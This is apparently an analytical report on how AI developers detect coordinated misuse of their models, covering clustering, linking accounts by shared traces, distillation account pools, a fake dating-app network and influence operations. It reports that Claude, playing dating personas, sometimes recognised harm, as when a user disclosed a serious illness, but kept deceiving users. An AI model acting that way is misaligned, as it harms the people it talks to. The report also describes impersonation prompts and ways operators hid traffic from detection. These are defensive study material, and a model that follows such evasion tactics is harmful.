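Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, rather than the large-scale disinformation and impersonation of candidates it had worried about. The 2024 policy banned all promotion of a candidate or party, including appeals for votes or donations. A volunteer who asked Claude for a leaflet supporting her neighbour's run for the school board would have broken the policy, even if everything in the leaflet was true.

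Anthropic has since changed its view of such requests. *An update on our election safeguards* describes a newer set of tests in which creating campaign content is an example of a legitimate request. Some of the activity that counted as misuse in 2024 would therefore probably be acceptable now. The number of removals depends on the rules at the time as much as on the quality of the detection.

Anthropic counted about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in the year to December 2024, including warnings and, in some cases, bans for repeat violators. The US election was the first to which it applied Clio, and a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the timing "better late than never". By then Anthropic had already prepared for votes in India, South Africa, Mexico, Britain, France and the European Union, so some of the enforcement actions can't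 have begun with Clio. The company doesn't say how many did.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the election watch describes a coordinated network, but the watch showed that a small team can use clustering to survey a sensitive subject without reading most of the conversations. It provides little evidence about how well clustering finds hidden operators, because ordinary campaigners have no particular reason to hide.

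### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic has never said how many accounts the three groups had or how long those accounts had been active. The paper uses the phrase "many different accounts" for the first two groups and "several" for the resellers, which could mean a few dozen or many thousands. Platformer reports that the spammers began "earlier this year", so they had been active for between a few days and almost nine months when Clio exposed them.

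Anthropic also has not published the number of false alarms. Staff might have opened ten suspicious clusters and found three that were abusive, which would be an excellent result. But what Anthropic has published would also fit their opening 3,000 clusters to find the same three, which would take much more staff time and mean reading the private conversations of many innocent people.

Perhaps the most important gap is that Anthropic hasn't released a comparison of Clio with its older tools for these cases. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reports that, according to Anthropic, Clio identified malicious uses that the company's top-down methods had not. But the older tools might have found the same accounts a week later, or might already have found them with slightly different settings. Anthropic could have tested this by running its keyword lists, its classifiers and a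 simple count of messages per account on the same traffic, then publishing the results beside Clio's.

A figure from elsewhere in the Clio paper gives a rough idea of how many of the role-play accounts the older tools might have flagged. In a sample from autumn 2024, Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. If each conversation had an independent 31% chance of being flagged, an account with ten of them would have about a 98% chance of at least one flag. However, copies of one prompt aren't independent. A classifier that misses the prompt once will probably miss it every time, and the whole group could then go unnoticed. So the older tools may have flagged nearly all of these accounts or almost none. Even if they flagged nearly all of them, the separate flags wouldn't have shown that the accounts belonged together.

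### Few later cases

Few, if any, cases published since 2024 are described as first detected by clustering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) comes closest to describing one. It covers a commercial influence operation, a fraud against job seekers, an attempt to break into security cameras and a beginner writing malware. Anthropic says that Clio, classifiers and the summaries of Sumers and colleagues helped it detect and investigate these cases, but doesn't say which method flagged each case first. Clustering seems unlikely to have found the security-camera case, since Anthropic mentions only one account.

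Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case. It accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. The detection tools Anthropic described, as reported by The Hacker News (2026), were classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting", although this case looks better suited to clustering than the smaller one. One network had mixed this traffic with unrelated requests from ordinary customers to make detection harder, which would also make its accounts harder to spot on a map of topics.

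The word "cluster" often appears in later reports, usually with a different meaning. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) uses it for a set of accounts that investigators have linked by any means. The report describes a "cluster of ChatGPT accounts" whose activity overlapped with that of publicly reported hacking groups. In at least one case, the email address used to register an account had also reportedly been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic's September 2026 report uses the word similarly, for groups of criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters.

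Few cases like those from 2024 have been reported since. This may be because developers prefer not to reveal how they detected an operation, just as Anthropic keeps Clio's number of clusters secret. Clustering may also have become so routine that developers don't think to mention it. Or investigations may more often start from something else, such as the lead from WhatsApp that led OpenAI to a Cambodian scam network, described in its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

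## Deciding whether similar accounts belong to one operation

Unrelated people often have similar conversations with Claude, so a cluster of similar conversations is not enough to show that the accounts belong to one operation. However the investigation began, investigators also need evidence that the same person or group controls the accounts. Much of that evidence comes from outside the conversations.

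### What ties accounts together

One common link between accounts is a *template*, a prompt that stays the same apart from a few details. Anthropic published an example in February 2026, when it accused the three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. The prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

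Timing is another link, because a program that runs many accounts often makes them active at the same moments. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) measured this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The study divided time into ten-minute windows and compared the windows in which two agents had posted, using a quantity called Jaccard similarity:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of windows. If one agent posted in 12 windows and another in 10, and they shared 8, then *J* = 8/14, or about 0.57. Two agents that picked their windows at random from a whole week would usually share none. The study found 160 pairs of agents with correlated timing.

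Unlike writing style, payment details and network addresses tie accounts to a person or a machine. Anthropic traced the February campaigns to particular companies partly through IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and *metadata*, the technical information that accompanies a request. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

Investigators can compare an account's activity with public information. Suppose ten accounts each draft a few comments about a new dam, and all the comments appear under one newspaper article the next day. The publication links the accounts and shows what the drafts were for. Anthropic checked the timing of one campaign against the public product roadmap of MiniMax, the company it suspected. In another campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the developer of the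 Kimi models.

### From pairs of accounts to a graph

Investigators can see which accounts belong together by drawing them as a *graph*, a set of points joined by lines. The usual method comes from research on social media, and *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes it. Researchers first choose *traces*, things that accounts under one operator might share, such as links, phrases or hours of activity. They join every account to its traces. Then they remove the traces and join the accounts directly, giving more weight to lines between accounts that have more in common. They delete the weak lines and look for groups of accounts that are still connected.

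Suppose accounts *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* all use the same template. *A* and *B* also share a payment card, and *B* and *C* share a server. *D* shares nothing else with them but uses the same university network as a fifth account, *E*. If a line joins each pair of accounts that share a trace, and its weight is the number of traces they share, the lines from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C* have a weight of two and the others have a weight of one. If an investigator deletes the lines of weight one, *A*, *B* and *C* remain as a group. If the investigator keeps them, the group also includes *D* and *E*, even though *E*'s user has never used the template and only studies at the same university as *D*'s user.

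Counting every trace equally is crude, since a shared card is stronger evidence of a link than a shared email provider. A simple remedy is to weight each trace by log₁₀(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the service and *n* is the number that have the trace. With a million accounts, a card that ten of them use has a weight of 5, while an email provider that 100,000 use has a weight of 1.

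False links are a serious problem in large graphs because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. Even if one innocent pair in a million has a strong link by chance, the graph will contain about 50 false links, and any one of them can merge two unrelated groups.

Researchers reduce such errors by combining several traces and filtering more strictly, but this misses some real members. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), a study of propaganda on Twitter, used five traces, including identical links, identical hashtags and rapid retweeting. Coordination can also be a matter of degree. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) describes a method that scores an account by how strict the filter must become before the account loses its last connection. In the example above, *D* and *E* drop out at the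 first step, while *A*, *B* and *C* last longer. A developer could ban the accounts with high scores and keep watching the others.

An investigator who selects accounts because they are alike and then cites that likeness as proof that they belong together is using circular reasoning. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) avoids this by first measuring whether a platform's overall results look distorted during some period, and fixing that evidence before looking at which accounts took part.

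The graph is most useful for finding members whose conversations look ordinary. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a test based only on what accounts asked. The test flagged 12–31% of the accounts in a model-copying campaign, and at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were part of the campaign. To find the rest, the paper looks for signs of the *dispatcher*, the program that hands out requests to the accounts.

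### Innocent reasons for looking alike

Popular prompts and shared homework make strangers' conversations look alike, and students working on a question in the same lesson also share their timing and their school's network. A marketing agency is even harder to tell from an abusive operation, because its staff may use the same template, company card and office connection, and the texts they write appear in public soon afterwards.

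In the agency's case, the investigator correctly concludes that one organisation runs the accounts, but this does not establish misuse. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) likewise states that its methods are not designed to separate malicious from harmless coordination. A developer has to establish both that the accounts have one operator and that the operator is breaking a rule.

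Ordinary software can also make strangers look coordinated. The White Helmets study mentions the share buttons on news sites, which fill in the same text for everyone who clicks, and shows how an investigator can test this explanation. Some suspicious accounts had shared a New York Times story through IFTTT, a service that automates posting. Their wording turned up in three times as many tweets within one minute. This happened a day before anyone shared the story through the newspaper's own website, so the share button could not have produced those tweets.

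The Moltbook study seems less careful here. Its largest "coordinated operation" consists of 2,411 posts of an identical command under 136 agent names. The command minted a cryptocurrency token, so unrelated people who wanted the token may have had to post the same text. The study also found 141 names that differ only in the number they contain, which is much better evidence of a single operator.

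Researchers and programmers also trigger false alarms. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested a monitor on a harmless evaluation, in which someone asks a model a long series of test questions. The monitor flagged the questions 42% of the time when they came from three accounts and 97% of the time when they came from ten. Dispatchers have innocent uses too, since users of open-source chat programs ask for features that spread their requests across several access keys.

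### Why one signal is seldom enough

Coordinated groups are rare, so even a good signal is unreliable. Suppose a run produces 2,000 clusters, and coordinated accounts are behind 10 of them. Suppose also that a signal such as synchronised timing catches 90% of the coordinated clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 9 coordinated clusters and about 40 innocent ones, so only about 18% of the flagged clusters would be coordinated.

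Now the investigator adds a second signal, such as shared payment details, which catches 80% of coordinated clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the two signals are independent, the second also flags about 7 of the 9 coordinated clusters but fewer than one of the 40 innocent ones. About 95% of the clusters with both flags are then coordinated, but requiring both flags misses nearly 3 of the 10 coordinated clusters.

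The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by the strength of each signal:

odds = (10 / 1,990) × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.80 / 0.01) ≈ 18

The first signal multiplies the odds that the accounts are coordinated rather than innocent by 45, and the second multiplies them by another 80. Odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95%.

This multiplication is valid only if innocent clusters that trip the first signal are no more likely than other innocent clusters to trip the second. In practice, they are often more likely to trip it. The agency's staff work the same hours because they have the same employer, who also pays for their accounts. Suppose agencies and classes account for so many of the 40 false flags that half of the 40 also share payment details. About 20 innocent clusters then trip both signals, along with the 7 coordinated ones, so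 only 27% of the clusters that trip both are coordinated, not the 95% that multiplying would give.

A second signal therefore helps most when its innocent causes differ from those of the first. For example, working in the same office can explain why twelve people share a network address and a payment card, but not why their drafts appear online as the opinions of twelve pensioners in different towns.

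This arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on a cluster alone. Tamkin and colleagues warn that automatic bans could affect people who had broken no rules. Even a correctly flagged cluster can include conversations from unrelated users. If about 3% of the conversations don't belong, as in the hand-checked clusters described earlier, a 300-conversation cluster flagged as a spam network would include about nine that someone outside the network may have written.

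Automated bans exist for model copying, where the evidence is often stronger. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* cites a false-positive rate below 0.1% for classifiers that now ban tens of thousands of accounts. If this rate is the share of honest accounts that the classifiers flag, a service with ten million honest accounts could wrongly ban up to 10,000 of them. If it is the share of bans that were mistaken, fewer than 50 of every 50,000 bans would be wrong. A developer that publishes such a rate should say which of the two it measured.

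When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can ask the account holder to verify their identity instead of banning the account immediately. It bans those who fail. This lets wrongly flagged users keep their accounts, though some honest users will surely refuse to hand over their documents.

### The account pools behind model copying

The largest account pools reported in 2026 were used for *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects to companies doing it covertly and without permission, typically through fraudulent accounts. It doesn't offer Claude in China, and Chinese companies usually reach the model through resellers that maintain large pools of accounts. The resellers found with Clio in 2024 had "several" accounts, while one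 network in the February 2026 disclosure ran more than 20,000 at once.

That disclosure attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Such a switch would be weak evidence by itself, because many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, but it is consistent with central control of the accounts.

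Anthropic's September 2026 report added campaigns by other companies and much larger numbers. The table shows some of the pools it describes, with average traffic per account calculated from the report's figures. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, and Xiaomi also develop AI models.

| Company and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
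| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

Alibaba's distillation campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, an average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. Counting messages could have picked out these accounts but could not have distinguished them from a busy company's software. The requests also shared one fixed prompt, meant to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, this prompt allowed Anthropic to attribute all the activity to a single effort.

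Moonshot's pool must have been much harder to spot. Six requests a day is what an ordinary person might send, although the reseller's accounts may have carried other traffic as well. The topics would not have revealed the pool either. Anthropic says the requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who believed that Kimi was answering them, so they were as varied as ordinary users' questions. One customer was building an internal system for a state-owned enterprise, and another wanted surveillance footage analysed. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected these 5,380 accounts, but it seems most likely to have used metadata and network evidence.

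The number of accounts Alibaba used depends on what one counts. Anthropic first accused the company in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes the letter, which Reuters saw. The text of the story carried by Euronext, a stock exchange operator, gives a total of almost 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives more than 3,500 accounts at the peak and describes two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts. All of these numbers could be right, since a pool that replaces its accounts every few days will use far more in six weeks than it has at any one time. But the September report doesn't reconcile them, and a reader who compared only the account totals might think the operation had shrunk.

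### Why Anthropic looks for the organisation

Banning a few accounts does little to stop someone who runs thousands and can replace them. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute the traffic from these pools of accounts to a specific organisation, so that it can act against everything the organisation uses. When it banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. An investigator who knew the organisation's habits could look for them in the new accounts, rather than having to start again because they had treated the first pool as a few thousand separate offenders.

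A pool of accounts often does not correspond to a single organisation. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers work for several customers. A graph built from payment details and network addresses would put all this traffic in one group, operated by the reseller. Grouping by shared prompts would instead separate the traffic by who wrote the requests. An investigator needs the payment and network evidence to close the pool, and the shared prompts to identify which company was copying Claude.

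Even a single account can have many users. Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. It looked like one researcher's account, but it belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days, so attributing them all to the virus researcher would have been a serious mistake. Anthropic traced the account operator's logins to network connections shared with a group of accounts it had already banned.

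Sometimes there is no pool of accounts to link to the company. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from services that other people used to access Claude. Those people were not working for SenseTime, so comparing their accounts could not have led to the company.

The accused companies have said little in reply. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters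 in June, and it had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. Distillation may be common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

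Outsiders can't check that charge, because Anthropic holds the payment records, addresses and metadata, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The charge does have some outside support. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that, CyberScoop reports, accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic extraction" from American models since 2024. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same evidence, which would make it weaker confirmation than it seems.

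### A dating network that looked like role-play

The September report also describes an operation whose victims were private individuals. An app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as the fake people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages from Claude. That averages roughly 500 messages per persona and at most about 94 per person.

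Users paid to keep talking after they used up their message allowance. The studio mixed human gig workers into the same feed, about one for every three personas. The workers made the service look genuine by taking video calls and following users on social media, which Claude could not do. The studio's software also faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

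Anthropic writes that the payments and the deception were "not visible from inside any exchange". The instructions told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, but a companion app whose customers know they are talking to an AI may use the same instruction to keep a character consistent. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway.

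Anthropic probably learned what the users believed by connecting the persona traffic with the studio's other work, since comparing the conversations could not have shown it. Anthropic had access to developer documentation for the apps, and it had banned accounts belonging to the studio's employees. The accounts that wrote the affectionate messages and those that built the apps look far more suspicious when examined together than separately.

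Of the other developers' models, one suggested replies to the gig workers and another made profile pictures, so Anthropic passed its findings to the companies concerned. It also gave Apple and Google details of the apps, which they could compare with their own records of who published the apps.

Anthropic doesn't say what first revealed the network. Nearly all of the network's accounts came through resellers' pools, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often shuts such accounts down. It may have noticed these accounts because of how they were opened, before it knew they belonged to a dating service.

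## Influence operations and how each was found

An influence operation has to publish its work, so outsiders can sometimes find it without seeing its conversations with an AI model. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude and says something about how it found each one. These cases are therefore a useful test of whether aggregate analysis exposes propaganda, although most of the explanations are only a single phrase.

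The table lists the operators as Anthropic identifies them. Reach ratings run from One (material that stays within one online community) to Six (material that provokes a policy response or calls for violence).

| Operator | Claude accounts | Scale | Reach | Stated first signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda, Central African Republic | 1 | daily items for an FM station | Four | tip from outside researchers |
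| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | 1 | about 70 fake news sites, at least 8,913 articles | Two | ongoing investigations "in the region" |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | 1 | about 1,000 fake X accounts | Two | internal detections |
| People producing content for Russian state media | 4 | articles and broadcast scripts for several outlets | not rated | internal detections |
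| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | 3 | promotion on more than 100 channels | Three | internal investigations |
| Supporter of the Awami League, Bangladesh | 29 | at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Three | internal investigations |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | not stated | more than 500 social media channels scraped | Two | internal investigations |
| Political marketer in Kenya | 1 | posts in batches of 50 | One | tip from OpenAI |
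| Operator working for UAE officials | 1 | about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three | internal investigations |

"Internal detections" suggests an automated alarm, perhaps from a classifier. An internal investigation could have started from almost anything, including an alarm, a cluster on Clio's map or a newspaper article. Anthropic doesn't name clustering as the first signal in any of the nine cases.

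Five of the operations ran on a single Claude account. Their hundreds of fake personas were on X, so investigators had no group of Claude accounts to find. Clustering might still have helped, since thousands of requests to rewrite news in one fixed format would probably form their own cluster. But counting messages or summarising the account's sessions could have identified the same account with less effort.

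Outside tips exposed two of these operations. Anthropic may have first detected the other seven through aggregate analysis, but readers can't tell from the published evidence.

The tip about the Central African Republic came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Most of what the account produced looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. But the user also had Claude write forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". One might expect checks on single conversations to catch some of this, but Anthropic says it first identified the network after the tip. The researchers also confirmed who was involved, which might not have been clear from Claude's logs alone.

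OpenAI provided the tip in the Kenyan case. The operator there used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. A reviewer who saw only these advertisements would have had little reason to suspect a political campaign.

### Seventy newsrooms and one account

LKM Company's account used Claude to write articles and rewrite real ones for websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles. The network published in about 20 languages and averaged roughly 127 articles per site.

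Anthropic dates the signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Legitimate newspapers can do this too when they run the same wire service story, but here somebody had adjusted the tone of each article for a different region, and the sites credited the articles to journalists who did not exist. The agency had also registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites through one deployment, which allowed investigators to connect them to a single operator.

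Comparing many texts revealed the coordination, but the texts were on the public web, where anyone could have compared them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the articles led it to the Claude account or the account led it to the articles. The date of 11 September doesn't settle this, because it may be when the articles appeared rather than when Anthropic noticed them.

In every request, the agency asked for the same data format, exact character limits and three or four links per article, which an honest automated publisher might also want. But the agency also had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. A reviewer would have to read at least two of these requests to see that the writer has no consistent opinion and is probably selling to both sides, because each request on its own just produces a slanted article.

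Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had an interest in the Congo conflict, but it couldn't confirm who was paying. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, although the 318 articles on the subject make up less than 4% of the total. The better evidence is on X, where most of the network's early fake followers had ties to Congo and the Congolese page was the most shared.

### A hundred batches of false news

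The Bangladeshi case best fits the definition of coordinated misuse because one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and avoid detection. A program called fake_news_3.py requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. They were meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters, many of whom read little.

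Anthropic's totals correspond to at least 100 batches, or between three and four per account. An account that sends four requests hardly stands out, and a classifier that missed the first would have had few more chances to flag the account. Clustering suits this pattern well because the requests all had the same unusual format and attacked the same parties in Bengali.

But a single conversation may also have been enough to reveal the operation. The operator described the output as "fake news" that should be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. Anthropic calls these internal descriptions, so it isn't clear whether they appeared in the prompts. If they did, even a simple text search could have found them.

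Anthropic expects the operator to return with new accounts and has built detections based on how the operation behaved. A second program queued videos on YouTube a month or more in advance, so some could have appeared after Anthropic banned the Claude accounts.

### Accounts that shared only a playbook

The accounts in the Iranian opposition network were much harder to link. Anthropic says they shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but it still connects them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the Council's media outlets.

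The users all worked through Viktor, an AI agent platform that ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files for each workspace. The files held lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. One user loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others. The users repeatedly wrote "per our contract", and a committee approved their work.

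Some of this would be weak evidence by itself. Any sympathiser might quote the movement's doctrine, and unrelated customers of one platform might start from the same standard files. The contracts and the committee are harder to explain without an employer. Anthropic thinks central direction is likely but says it can't verify how much there was. Comparing the workspaces probably contributed more here than in any of the other eight cases, but it did so by connecting the accounts, and Anthropic doesn't say what first drew attention to them.

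The worst conduct was visible without comparing conversations. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. They told Claude in Persian that it was now that person, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation. The network also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and grouped its targets by details such as city, occupation and arrest history.

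### Matching a model's output to public posts

A developer has a record of what its model wrote and when, so investigators can search public websites for the same words. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) relies heavily on this method. One ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none openly connected to Rybar. Each tweet could have come from an independent commentator, but the prompt showed that all six had the same author.

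A match doesn't prove that this author controls the accounts. OpenAI couldn't establish how the texts reached the accounts, some of which also posted material that ChatGPT hadn't written. An operator can also make matching harder by editing the text. In a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, someone removed the em dashes from an article before publication. The article was otherwise almost identical to ChatGPT's version, so a search that tolerates small differences would still find it.

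In the Rudnev campaign, matching also connected ChatGPT users in different countries. The activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, but comments from different ChatGPT accounts sometimes appeared under the same post.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found comments and images from both clusters on X.

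OpenAI then linked the tariff campaign to other X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have found them by matching posts to ChatGPT's output. It made the link because they reposted the campaign's material, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet by a stranger within a few hours. This is weaker evidence than matching text, and OpenAI was itself the target of the false claims it was investigating.

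OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how public evidence can extend an investigation. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The articles on the institute's website had not come from ChatGPT, but OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations has since reported that at least three of its current and former experts were on the institute's list of affiliates, and that none of them had heard of the institute. OpenAI says it can't determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

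In all three reports, the matching starts from accounts that OpenAI had already identified, so it doesn't explain how those accounts were first found. OpenAI gives the first signal for only one of February's four influence operations, a Russian campaign in Africa that it began investigating after a lead from Meta. It doesn't say how it found the June clusters. At a public event, OpenAI said its investigators used "a mix of OpenAI technology and traditional investigative methods", which is too vague to explain how they found any particular operation.

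A developer could also use a lead from a social media company to search its own records for text that the platform has found suspicious. Meta had banned several pages in the African campaign that posed as local news outlets, so it had such text. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the lead this way.

### Operators who described their own work

Some people who run influence operations also use AI models for office work. One user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so OpenAI could learn the scale of the operations from a single ChatGPT account.

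The same thing happened with a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an NPR story, the operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. The operators ran a think tank whose local researchers apparently didn't know who employed them. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article relaying NBC News, reports about salaries, hiring and dismissals led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the organisation rather than just working for it.

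Operators in Anthropic's cases made similar mistakes. The Iranian state operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. The operator who worked for UAE officials gave Claude a file naming the senior officials who were to receive the work.

A single internal report can reveal more about an operation than many of its posts, but operators exaggerate to impress their superiors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. Investigators therefore need to check claims in internal reports against public evidence.

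### What low reach can prove

The table rates operations on a scale that Nimmo designed for comparing them while they are still running (*The Breakout Scale*, 2020). Outsiders can seldom measure whether propaganda has changed anyone's mind, but they can often see where it has spread. The scale is based on *breakouts*, moments when a message spreads on its own into a new community.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
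|---|---|
| One | one community on one platform |
| Two | several platforms without a breakout, or one platform with a breakout |
| Three | breakouts on several platforms |
| Four | mainstream media |
| Five | celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat the message |
| Six | a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

By these definitions, two of Anthropic's ratings look too high. Anthropic puts the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience. It gives the UAE operation the same rating because the activity ran across several platforms. Nimmo's own example of Category Two is a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where only other members of the network reacted. He also observes that operations seldom stay in Category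 Three for long, because a story that spreads on several platforms usually attracts journalists.

Reach often depends more on who distributes a text than on how it was written. One of the six tweets from the Rybar prompt, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. The October disclosures fit this pattern. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI put an Iranian operation's articles in Category Four because real outlets published them, but put its social media comments only in Category Two.

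The Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI placed in Category Five. In one of its schemes, people posing as a Peruvian education authority tricked schools into organising activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. The emails to the schools and the news coverage helped this scheme far more than a large volume of AI-written posts could have.

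Low reach can mean that a developer caught an operation early, but it can also mean that an old operation failed. Nimmo's scale rates an operation at one moment, and the operation's category can change. In September 2014, Russia's Internet Research Agency had accounts on many platforms but little genuine spread. By late 2016 it had reached the top category, so stopping it in 2014 would have prevented much of its spread.

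Many operations attract little engagement. The Chinese user's reports mentioned one unit that had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

Low reach is weak evidence that a developer caught an operation early if most operations caught late also have low reach. Suppose a developer catches half of operations early, and 90% of those have low reach, compared with 80% of those it catches late. Learning that an operation had low reach then raises the probability of an early catch only from 50% to about 53%. In the French agency case, Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early, before it could build an authentic audience", but by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles.

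High reach doesn't prove late detection either. A campaign that broadcasts through an established radio station has listeners on its first day. Judging whether detection was early requires knowing when the operation began using the model, and most published cases don't include that date.

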